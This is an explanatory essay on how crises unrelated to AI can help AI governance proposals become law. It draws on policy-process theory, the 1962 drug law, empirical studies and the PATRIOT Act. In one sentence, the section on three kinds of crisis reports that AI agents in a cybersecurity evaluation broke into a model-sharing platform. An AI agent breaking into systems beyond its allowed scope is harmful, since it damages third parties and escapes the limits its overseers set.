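# Crises unrelated to AI and the passage of AI governance proposals: what past shocks changed and what to have drafted

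## How a crisis can change rules for a technology that did not cause it

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, standards and institutions through which governments and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it exists only as proposals, such as licensing the most capable models, requiring developers to report accidents, or exempting developers from state laws. Such proposals can wait for years until a crisis leads a government to adopt one within weeks, even if the crisis has nothing to do with the proposal's subject. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress widened electronic surveillance in the USA PATRIOT Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union loosened its rules on genetically modified medicines. In the law that followed the 2008 financial crash, Congress gave consumers a right to obtain their own financial data. Each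 of these was a carrier crisis, meaning a crisis that leads lawmakers to change the rules for a technology that did not cause it.

### Three kinds of crisis

Sometimes the technology itself causes the crisis, as when a reactor melts down or a medicine injures the people who take it. An AI example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described that August. Such incidents are a useful comparison, but they are not carrier crises for AI, because AI caused them.

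In other crises, the technology plays a part but is not the original cause. For example, attackers might plan a bombing over encrypted messages, or trading software might speed up a bank run that bad loans started. Some crises, such as an earthquake or a drought, may have no connection with the technology. Both kinds can become carrier crises.

Whether a crisis counts as unrelated depends on the technology in question, and people dispute the answer. The political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and his *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes participants in the debate giving the event whatever meaning suits their goals. Advocates of AI rules therefore have a reason to say that an unrelated crisis involved AI, and opponents have a reason to deny it.

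### Kingdon's three streams

Most research on the subject starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on his interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, collecting possible answers and choosing the best one had no fixed order, although common sense suggests that officials do them in that sequence. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he treated these activities as separate streams that run side by side and can meet in any order.

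In the problem stream, bad conditions compete for the attention of officials who can deal with only a few of them. A condition gets more attention when statistics worsen, when reports show that an existing programme is failing, or when a disaster strikes. An event draws more attention if it confirms a worry that people already had. Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that attention may last only when policymakers know that somebody has a solution.

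The solutions come from the policy stream, where researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts exchange and revise ideas. Kingdon compared it to a primeval soup. The ideas that survive are workable, fit specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, are acceptable to the public and have some chance of being received well by elected officials. This process takes years or decades, and proposals often lose some of their content along the way. Meanwhile, supporters get people used to a proposal by circulating papers, testifying at hearings and discussing it over lunch.

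The motive to act comes from the politics stream, which includes the national mood, pressure from organised interests and, above all, who is in office. Often that motive comes only when an election changes the government or the balance in Congress.

A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, interest group leaders and others with the knowledge, stubbornness and luck to use the moment. In Kingdon's description, they keep a finished proposal ready and watch for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone has used them. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares the moment to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. People can choose the technology and prepare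 for the launch, but they can't control the weather. Cairney stresses that it is too late to begin designing a proposal once the window opens.

Two of Kingdon's three streams can be enough to put a subject on the agenda, according to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*. On Kingdon's account, adoption needs all three. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as government formally selecting one idea over its competitors. A crisis can therefore lead to speeches and hearings about AI without producing a binding rule.

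Kingdon also described spillover, in which a window opening for one subject makes a window for a similar subject more likely. Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978 and trucking two years later. The winning coalition could turn to a new target and cite the precedent, and politicians who had gained credit once saw a way to gain it again. Airlines and trucking are similar industries, but a drought has little in common with an AI model, so a carrier crisis needs something more to connect it to an AI proposal. One connection is a link, the reason advocates give for treating their proposal as an answer to the crisis. Another is a vehicle, the bill, regulation or order to which they attach the proposal.

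Kingdon's scheme is easier to use for describing events than to test. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but Cairney complains that most researchers who use the scheme borrow the metaphor and do little to connect it with their evidence. Kingdon built it for the US federal government, where power is scattered, and it seems to fit less well where a single party can control both parliament and the legislative timetable, as in Britain. It explains well why a finished proposal has an advantage over an unfinished one, but it doesn't estimate how likely the finished proposal is to pass, which statistical studies of crises try to do.

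### Focusing events and ideas lying around

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland narrowed the term in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. Under his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable area or community, or points to possible future harm to one. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

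The term includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get or what will come of it. Birkland looks for effects over the following two years, and often there are few. School shootings in the United States draw heavy political attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to keep the other's out. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open more often after experience has built up over several events. In Birkland's later view, an event that matters breaks a deadlock or speeds up a trend already under way. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a years-long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act passed in 1990.

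Some of the largest crises do not meet the definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not one in the strict sense, since it spread over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it had no single location. It still took over the agendas of Congress and the national press. "Crisis" and "focusing event" should therefore remain separate terms, because a slow crisis may lead to several rules about unrelated technologies and a focusing event may lead to none.

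The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that "only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change," and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought the basic job of people like himself was to keep alternatives alive until they became politically possible. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay for people new to Washington policymaking, accepts this at "about 90% strength" but quibbles with the "only". A reader commented beneath the essay that the Trump administration has made many changes far outside the previous consensus with no crisis to prompt them. In Kingdon's terms, a new government can open a window by itself. Friedman's claim that existing ideas limit the response to a crisis is safer, because it doesn't depend on crises being necessary for change.

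### Why blocking gets harder

A bill in the US Congress normally has to get through committees, votes in both chambers, often a negotiation between them, and the president. Opponents can stop it at any of these points, so supporters have to win at every one. The process therefore strongly favours doing nothing. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* argues that this is usually healthy, because random changes to policy do more harm than good.

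In quiet times, a small group handles most policy subjects: a committee, an agency, the industry and some specialists. Political scientists call it a policy monopoly when such a group dominates a subject, usually in favour of leaving things as they are. Birkland describes how an event can move a subject from that group to presidents and party leaders, who deal with it in public. The new attention is mostly hostile to the existing arrangement. A committee chair who could once block a bill unnoticed now has to explain why, and may be blamed for the next disaster.

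Leaders also use existing plans because they must show quickly that they are acting. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and Timothy Geithner, who then headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summed up the period as "Plan beats no plan."

The blocking points are still there, though, and opponents can try to delay a proposal until the alarm fades and people start to look at what it would cost. A crisis also tends to push unrelated subjects down the agenda. Many specialist circles can work on many subjects at once, but Birkland notes that the top of the political system handles subjects one after another. AI would usually be among the subjects pushed down, unless somebody connects it to the crisis.

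Many vehicles for unrelated proposals are bills that legislators feel they must pass anyway, such as those that fund the government or pay for disaster relief. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that US procedure lets people attach favoured solutions to other bills in progress, and that a major bill that looks likely to pass attracts many such attempts. A legislator who would happily vote down a separate AI bill may not want to vote down flood relief to stop two pages on AI. This works equally well for a clause that exempts AI developers from rules and for one that binds them.

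### The 1962 drug law

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust and monopoly subcommittee, opened hearings on the economics of the drug industry. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) recounts testimony about a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make and sold for 14 cents, a price the maker had set based on competition from insulin. After 17 months of hearings and more than 10,000 pages of testimony, Kefauver introduced a bill, S. 1552. One provision would have kept a new drug off the market unless it worked better than older ones. Kefauver intended this as a measure against monopoly, to stop companies from obtaining new patents on trivial variations of existing compounds.

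The manufacturers' association told Congress that the bill threatened the industry's existence, and drug companies bought magazine advertisements that compared American medicine with Soviet medicine. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to give up any provision, and the Kennedy administration, which had recently won a very narrow election, stopped using its political influence to help him.

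Then Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused thousands of children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, had refused to approve it because the safety data were inadequate. But its American distributor had already sent it to 1,200 doctors. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports 17 affected births in the United States.

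Kefauver revised his bill to include provisions that FDA staff had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. According to TIME's *Medicine* (1962), congressional leaders who had spent months on rival bills now feared public indignation and quickly agreed on a compromise. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to none on 4 October 1962 (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and Kennedy signed it six days later. The bill kept its number, S. 1552, but its contents had changed a good deal.

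| Subject | Kefauver's original bill | The law of October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Compulsory licences to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of eight percent | No change to patent law |
| Proof that a drug works | New drugs had to outperform older ones | New drugs had to work, on evidence from well-controlled studies |
| Advertising | FDA to check whether claims were true | FDA control of prescription drug advertising, with side effects included |
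| Names | A simple generic name beside every brand name | Generic name in type at least half the size of the brand name |

Only some parts of the 1962 drug law addressed the weakness that thalidomide had exposed in the testing of unapproved drugs. Before 1962, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, a company could distribute such drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as the label marked them as investigational. The new law required animal tests first, including tests on pregnant animals, and the informed consent of human subjects. It also required proof that a drug was effective, which had little to do with the disaster. The scandal was about birth defects, not about whether thalidomide worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law, which covered only safety. The effectiveness rule passed because it was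 already in the bill and fit the broad aim of protecting the public from bad medicines. Compulsory patent licences were in the same bill but did not fit that aim, and Congress took them out.

Thalidomide was a drug disaster that changed drug law, so it is not a clean example of a crisis changing the rules for a technology that did not cause it. It supports a narrower point, that a proposal can pass because of a different problem from the one its author wanted to solve. The connection between a crisis that did not involve AI and a rule about AI would be less direct. Congress might also have passed a drug law without thalidomide, since both houses were already working on drug bills. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's history, sensibly credits Kefauver's hearings with much of the law and the disaster with forcing its passage.

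Kefauver did badly on drug prices, the issue he had started with. TIME expected that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents. The effectiveness trials also lengthened drug development, as Wilkening notes, and in 1984 Congress extended patent protection for new drugs to make up for time spent on approval.

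## Estimating how often crises lead to new law

The 1962 drug law is evidence that a disaster can help a stalled proposal pass Congress, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Anyone deciding how much time to spend preparing AI proposals for a crisis needs some idea of the odds. Nobody seems to have measured how often crises change the rules for technologies that did not cause them. Researchers have measured related things, including whether countries improve their disaster policy after worse disasters and whether US states change their gun laws after mass shootings. Their findings are much less encouraging than the famous cases.

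### Why famous cases mislead

People who write about crises and policy usually start with an important law, such as the USA PATRIOT Act, and work back to the event before it. This method misses crises that led to no new law. Drawing general conclusions from cases chosen for how they turned out is a form of selection bias. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, point out that earlier research on natural hazards relied mainly on one or a few cases. Some of those studies concluded that hazards bring major reform, and others that hazards reinforce existing policy.

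Even a very large crisis can lead to little policy change on the problem behind it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the toll of COVID-19 at 15 million to 35 million excess deaths. Yet governments have done little of what would limit the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. The pandemic did loosen European rules on genetically modified medicines, so a crisis may sometimes change policy more on a side issue than on its main problem.

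Selection bias also distorts estimates of how much it helps to have a ready text, meaning a proposal already written in legal language. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 crises occur, 10 of them lead to a law, and 8 of those 10 laws come from a ready text. Someone who studied only the 10 laws would conclude that a ready text is nearly essential, but its effect can't be estimated without the 90 crises that led to no law. If supporters had a ready text in 72 of those 90, then 8 of the 80 crises with a text led to a law, as did 2 of the 20 without one. Both rates are 10%, so having a text made no difference. If supporters had a ready text in only 12 of the 90, the rates are 40% with a text and 2.5% without.

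A further problem is that some laws, perhaps including the 1962 drug law, would have passed without the crisis. Case histories are still the best evidence of how a draft becomes law after a shock, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

### Disasters and mass shootings

Nohrstedt and colleagues studied whether countries that suffer more disasters do more to prepare for them. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2005, countries scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015. They also used a database of 10,976 hazard events since 1970 to assess whether 2007–2011 was unusually bad for each country by its own standards, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses.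 The sample included 85 countries.

Most of the countries (63) reported improvement, but the average gains were only about a fifth of a point. Countries with a worse run of disasters did not improve more, and the correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It changed little between richer and poorer countries, across types of hazard, or when "unusual" was measured against the past 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their 30-year averages. Chile's score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain, while Japan's did not change, even though its losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

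Officials scored their own countries, with no outside check. An average over 22 broad activities can also hide a single important statute. Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima meltdowns, but still scored zero, so the result doesn't rule out disasters changing particular laws. The finding is that a worse run of disasters does not by itself lead governments to broader reform, even in the policy area closest to the disaster. An AI proposal is further removed from the disaster, but it may need much less from the government, since two pages in a relief bill can pass without a wider shift in policy.

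Mass shootings allow a sharper comparison, because each year they happen in some US states and not others, and states keep records of every gun bill. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) uses about 25 years of state legislation to compare what legislatures did after a mass shooting with what they did otherwise. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced 15% more gun bills. Per death, mass shootings had about 66 times as much effect on the number of gun bills as ordinary gun homicides.

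Which laws passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. In Democratic-controlled legislatures, the researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws enacted. They may still have responded, since few gun laws pass in any one year and a modest effect would be hard to detect. But the findings are a serious problem for the assumption that a shocking event favours regulation, because legislators responded according to what they already believed.

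Gun policy is unusual in having well-organised groups on both sides and voters who mostly made up their minds long ago. Party positions on AI are less settled, so the effect of party could be smaller and harder to predict. After the same blackout or flood, one government might adopt a rule that binds AI developers and another might exempt them. In a comment to the UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected that better-organised supporters of gun control would now have specific policies to promote each time the issue made the news, as earlier campaigners had not. The study itself did not test this prediction. Opposition can also continue after a law passes, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun laws.

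### Votes while the news is elsewhere

A mass shooting draws attention to guns, but for AI, a hurricane would usually draw attention away from whatever Congress was doing. In *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) measured how members of the US House of Representatives vote on days when attention is drawn away like this. They used about 217,000 individual decisions from 666 final-passage votes between 2005 and 2018.

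For each bill, they estimated what voters in a member's district wanted by looking at people there who had donated to political campaigns, using each donor's employer or cause to infer which side of the bill that person was on. They coded a member as voting with the district if more than 62.5% of those donors were on the member's side. Then they added up the campaign money the member had received in the previous election cycle from interest groups on the opposite side. Finally, they identified the days when a deadly disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting in the United States had filled the news. For example, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston on 17 June 2015, and the next day the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices.

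Members voted with their districts 74.1% of the time. On ordinary days, about $11,000 more from groups opposed to the district's position was associated with an 8.3-point rise in the chance of voting against the district. On days when the shock dominated the news, the same amount was associated with a 20.8-point rise. Money from groups that agreed with the district had no such extra effect on those days. Balles and colleagues found no clear difference from normal in the days just before or after the peak, when the news was still somewhat crowded.

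Party leaders also seemed to take advantage of the days after a shock. When different parties controlled the branches of government, the majority then held votes on more bills that donors wanted and districts opposed. Bills it took up after a shock were also more likely to reach their final vote on the same day.

These results rest on only 63 votes at the peak of a shock. Donors are richer than most voters, although the researchers checked their measure against California ballot results and national surveys, and it matched well. They did not try to show that donations buy votes in general, since groups also give to politicians who already agree with them. In about four-fifths of the individual decisions, the member had received no money from the opposing side. The researchers also studied how members voted, not whether bills became law.

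The study also excluded 21 bills related to the shock, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack. Its findings therefore apply to proposals that pass while public attention is elsewhere, and reveal little about proposals presented as responses to the crisis. On such days, the advantage goes to donors with a vote scheduled, which could include an AI company seeking an exemption or a rule that burdens its rivals. A proposal with broad public support but no wealthy backers gains nothing from a crowded news day, so its supporters have more reason to spend that day checking which other bills are up for a vote.

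### How long people accept lost liberties

Some AI proposals would require people to give up a little privacy or freedom, for instance by proving their identity before using a powerful model. Officials may expect the public to accept this in a crisis. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans shortly after the September 2001 attacks and found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. People with little trust in government were less willing to trade civil liberties for security.

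For the work that became *Negative Liberty*, the political scientist Darren Davis surveyed about 1,450 people between November 2001 and January 2002. He re-interviewed 679 of them in 2003 and 349 in 2004, adding new respondents each time. On each subject, people chose between a statement favouring security and one favouring civil liberties. The table gives the percentage who chose civil liberties, and its later columns cover only the people interviewed again.

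| Subject | 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties in general | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Searches and seizures | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| Wiretapping | 65 | 61 | 67 |
| National identity cards | 46 | 42 | 42 |
| Teachers criticising US policy | 38 | 50 | 53 |
| Guilt by association | 28 | 25 | 25 |

The answers differ far more between topics than between years. People gave up some liberties, such as protection against guilt by association, but most held on to others even within months of the attacks. Only support for teachers' freedom to criticise policy recovered much, so the answers don't quite fit the idea that a frightened public gives up its liberties and then wants them back.

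President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which widened electronic surveillance, on 26 October 2001, about three weeks before the interviews began. Nearly two-thirds of respondents still took the civil-liberties side on wiretapping. But when interviewers asked about the law itself, 62% of respondents in 2003 and 58% in 2004 expected it to make them safer. Over the same period, the share who thought it would reduce their civil liberties rose from 40% to 46%. Most people can evidently support a proposal that contains a power they dislike, so polls on its separate parts are a poor guide to its chances of passing.

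Trust in government faded much faster. Davis cites polls in which 30% of Americans trusted the government in March 2001, 65% did after the September 11 attacks, and 49% did by that December. The Independent Institute puts the figure back at about 30% by late 2004. In Davis's statistical model of the first survey, people who felt threatened and always trusted the government took the civil-liberties side 46% to 50% of the time, compared with 67% to 72% for people who felt no threat and never trusted it. Later changes in trust helped explain changes in people's answers, but changes in how threatened they felt did not. Public support for giving an agency new powers over AI users would therefore be highest in the first few weeks after a crisis, and would then depend on how well the government had behaved.

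Davis had no matching survey from before the attacks, so he could not measure how much they changed opinion. People who agreed to a third interview may also differ from those who dropped out. Older polls suggest that an attack's effect on opinion fades somewhat, but not consistently. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. When another pollster asked the same question in March 1996, 32% thought so. But the share willing to give up some liberties themselves was 57% in April 1995 and 58% in August 1996.

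The pandemic produced a much larger set of surveys. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, questioned hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries. Many would give up rights for better public health. People at greater risk from the disease were more willing to do so, and poorer people were less willing. Willingness fell gradually as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, and new information could shift people's answers. Both sets of surveys are about limits on respondents' own freedom, so they offer only weak guidance on the many AI proposals that restrict companies instead.

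### The argument against waiting for a crisis

AI policy specialists have mostly argued about "warning shots" or "wake-up calls", meaning harms from AI itself that are bad enough to change politics. Much of the argument also applies to carrier crises.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht complains that people often pitch politically impossible AI policies and, when challenged, reply that a shock will soon make them possible. He doubts that the shock will arrive in a useful form. Safeguards may prevent the smaller harms that would have alarmed people, near-misses seldom make national headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually to make the news. If a serious harm occurs, investigators may need years to discover that AI contributed to it. A cyberattack that AI made easier looks at first like any other cyberattack, so governments would respond with better firewalls and stricter rules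 for infrastructure companies.

Leicht also worries that the wrong event will come first. A deepfake that set off a stock market panic would make politicians care about deepfakes, and a wave of layoffs would give a say to unions and employers, who may distrust frontier AI specialists. Politicians would then have taken positions and passed laws, making a later, more relevant shock less useful. In his words, "Any policy platform contingent on wake-up calls takes a substantial risk." He adds that some proposals may never have a better opportunity than the present one.

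His point about slow investigations matters less for a carrier crisis, since nobody has to establish that AI caused it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions that an event must meet to produce effective action. One is that people see AI as the cause, but whether it really was the cause is not critical. Advocates could dishonestly blame AI for a crisis it didn't cause, and opponents would be right to object. Leicht's worry about governments consulting the wrong people is more serious for a carrier crisis than for an AI accident. After a drought, ministers call in water experts, and the natural result is a law about water.

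The same post adds that the event has to turn people against further AI development, a condition that supporters of regulation tend to overlook. In a pandemic, doctors and drug companies would probably use AI in the response, giving governments a reason to speed up its adoption. A military crisis could have the same effect. Both are better opportunities for loosening AI rules than for tightening them.

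The post also covers which events people notice. In 2015, attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community paid much attention. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to petrol queues, panic buying and direct involvement by the White House. Estimates of how likely a crisis is should therefore count events that disrupt daily life, and give less weight to technical severity.

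Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticizes the hope that a disaster will bring "easy, free support." In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone." One reader commented that advocates could avoid the moral discomfort of hoping for disasters by hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, and preparing for moments when politicians are unusually attentive for whatever reason. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues, with moderate uncertainty, that such preparation is neglected and could achieve a lot for the effort.

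These writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Leicht himself wants more preparation, especially faster ways to identify AI's part in a harm and alliances with groups that a shock might suddenly make influential. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues against waiting, but says advocates can work on having a policy response ready whatever the event turns out to be. A rough calculation helps to separate the decision to prepare for a crisis from the decision to count on one.

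### A worked estimate

Suppose someone has a finished AI proposal that could plausibly address five kinds of crisis, such as a pandemic or a bank failure. The probabilities here are all assumptions, chosen to show how to combine the estimates. Each kind of crisis has a 20% chance of occurring within three years, or roughly once every 13 years. If it occurs, there is a 25% chance that politicians accept the link between the crisis and the proposal. If they accept it, there is a 40% chance that the proposal passes.

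The chance that the proposal passes through any one kind of crisis is the product of the three figures, 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2%. If the five kinds are independent, the chance that it fails through all of them is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. That leaves a chance of about 9.6% that it passes through at least one.

There is about a 67% chance that at least one of the five crises occurs. When at least one does, the proposal passes only about one time in seven, so a well-prepared person would usually see a crisis but no new law.

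The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, the chance of passage without a ready text is 10% instead of 40%.

| Assumption changed | Through one kind of crisis | Through any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 9.6% |
| No ready text | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Each crisis half as likely | 1% | 4.9% |
| Link twice as likely to be accepted | 4% | 18.5% |
| Passage certain once politicians accept the link | 5% | 22.6% |

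On these figures, having a text ready adds about 7 percentage points, since even an unprepared proposal has some chance. It roughly quadruples the odds, but only because we assume that it raises the chance of passage from 10% to 40%, which no study has measured. The research on disasters and mass shootings gives some reason to think 40% is too high. If the chance were 10% even with a text, drafting one in advance would not have improved the odds.

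Many people could easily do better on the second-last row by choosing a proposal with a more convincing link to the crisis. This helps as much as doubling the chance of passage would, and it takes less work than another round of legal drafting. Better drafting can't make up for a weak link. Even a text that was certain to pass once politicians accepted the link would succeed less than a quarter of the time, because three out of four crises would never get that far.

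The routes are probably not independent, so having more of them helps less than it appears to. A government that dislikes the proposal will dislike it as much after a flood as after a bank failure. Suppose, as an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that politicians would accept the link and pass the proposal after any of the five crises, and a 90% chance that they would refuse after all of them. The overall chance of passage then falls from 9.6% to 6.7%.

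Having a text ready does not make a crisis more likely or affect who is in power when one occurs. Opponents of a proposal can have texts ready too, and the same calculation applies to their chance of passing something in the opposite direction. The estimate also excludes the chance of adoption by ordinary routes. Advocates can keep both chances by finishing the text while they campaign, but if they drop a campaign for one of the bills that stalled in the autumn of 2026 to wait for a crisis, they give up the ordinary routes for a chance of about one in ten.

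A 9.6% chance in each three-year period gives about a 26% chance over nine years, provided that somebody keeps the text current throughout. This is hard with AI, because a definition of the most capable models that fits in 2026 is unlikely to fit in 2035.

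## Choosing a proposal that fits the crisis: surveillance law after terrorist attacks

A crisis helps a proposal only if politicians accept the link between the two. For example, several proposals about the internet were pending at the time of the September 2001 attacks, and they fared very differently. Within six weeks, Congress gave investigators wider powers to wiretap and to trace internet traffic. A senator's call for government access to encryption keys never became a bill. Internet privacy bills that had looked promising a year earlier did not pass.

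The September 11 hijackers took over the planes with knives. They also used phones and email, as almost any plotters would. The internet played a part in the attacks but did not cause them, which makes the attacks a carrier crisis for internet law.

### Six weeks from attack to law

On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, President Bush told Attorney General John Ashcroft to make sure that such attacks did not happen again. In *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, Wong (2005) treats that instruction as the start of the Act.

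Some senators moved faster than Ashcroft's department. On 13 September Orrin Hatch, Dianne Feinstein and Jon Kyl offered an amendment to a bill funding the Departments of Commerce, Justice and State. It would let investigators trace a computer attack nationwide with a single court order, and it would add terrorism and computer crime to the offences for which they could get a wiretap. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, complained that he had first seen it about 30 minutes earlier. He read out a clause made up mostly of references to other statutes and asked whether anybody could explain it. The Senate adopted the amendment that night by voice vote.

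Kyl answered that senators had been considering these ideas for years. In the Congressional Record transcript, *Departments of Commerce, Justice, and State, the Judiciary, and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2001), he lists hearings, expert commissions and repeated requests from the FBI. He estimated that the Senate had already passed about half of the amendment in an earlier bill. He said the proposals were "in effect lying on the table waiting for us," which is close to Friedman's phrase about ideas lying around.

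| Date in 2001 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Senate adopts the surveillance amendment |
| 19 September | Ashcroft delivers the administration's draft; Leahy gives him a rival outline |
| 25 September | Ashcroft takes questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee for an hour and three-quarters |
| 30 September | Leahy and the administration agree on several court checks; the administration backs out within two days |
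| 4 October | Senate leaders of both parties introduce a compromise bill |
| 11 October | Senate passes it, 96 to 1 |
| 12 October | House passes a similar bill |
| 24 October | House passes the final version |
| 25 October | Senate passes the final version, 98 to 1 |
| 26 October | Bush signs the USA PATRIOT Act |

Much of this chronology comes from Leahy's speech on the day of the final Senate vote, in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). Leahy had negotiated the bill and wanted credit for improving it, so his account of who gave way is less reliable than his dates. He also noted that Senate leaders did not send the bill to committee, that House leaders never called a conference to reconcile the two versions, and that Ashcroft had still not answered senators' written questions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Congress had taken a year to pass its main anti-terrorism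 law.

### Which surveillance powers were new

Wong calls the Act entirely the Bush administration's brainchild, but later concedes that Ashcroft did not invent all of it and that members of Congress had already introduced many of the measures. The surveillance sections mostly fit the later account. The table compares the law before and after the Act for the four main surveillance sections. It draws on Leahy's speech and on *Wiretapping Provisions of Anti-Terrorism Legislation* (2001), a critical summary by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

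| Power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing orders (section 216) | Written for telephone lines, valid in one court's district | Cover internet traffic, valid nationwide |
| Roving wiretaps in intelligence cases (section 206) | An order covered one named provider | One order follows the person |
| Business records (section 215) | Only certain kinds of record, and only about a suspected foreign agent | Any record or object relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation |
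| Purpose of an intelligence wiretap (section 218) | Foreign intelligence had to be "the purpose" | It need only be "a significant purpose" |

**Tracing orders** had the longest history. A pen register records the numbers that somebody dials, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers of incoming calls. A judge had to approve either one if a prosecutor certified that the results would be relevant to an investigation. The statute described a device attached to a telephone line, so it was a poor fit for the internet. Leahy gave the example of a hacker who broke into Defense Department computers in 1996 through a machine at Harvard. The local phone company could trace the calls only as far as a long-distance carrier. By the time investigators applied for an order covering that carrier, the hacker had stopped using the connection.

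In February 2000, Kyl and Charles Schumer introduced a bill to fix this. CDT (2000), an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, treated it as a response to recent attacks that had overwhelmed websites with traffic. The Justice Department wanted the same change, and urged Congress to update the law at hearings on Carnivore, the FBI's email-monitoring system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000 (H.R. 5018)* (2000). Leahy had proposed his own versions in 1998, 1999 and 2000, the first with Ashcroft, then a senator. The same proposal was therefore linked to hackers in 2000 and to terrorists in 2001. When Senator Carl Levin asked on 13 September 2001 whether the new standards would apply to all criminal investigations, Hatch confirmed that they would.

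The Act also left out a check on tracing orders that the earlier bills had contained. Leahy wanted judges to be able to examine the facts behind a request for an order. The House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000* (2000) recommended a bill that would have made prosecutors show specific facts to a judge, and the Clinton administration supported a similar change. The Bush administration refused, and Congress passed the wider power without the stricter check. AI proposals that are bargains, such as new powers for a regulator in exchange for legal protection for developers, face a serious risk that officials in a crisis will take only the half they want. Putting both halves in one clause would make this harder, though a determined negotiator could still split it.

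**Roving wiretaps** were the simplest case. Since 1986, Congress had let criminal investigators get an order that followed a suspect from phone to phone, and Leahy had been the main Senate sponsor. Section 206 extended the idea to investigations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which lets a special court approve spying on foreign powers and their agents. Leahy and Ashcroft agreed on it early. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Anti-Terrorism Program* quoted Feinstein making the public argument that investigators had to get a separate order for each phone line, so terrorists could escape surveillance by changing phones. This wasn't quite accurate, since criminal investigators had been able to get roving orders for 15 years, but it was short and easy to follow.

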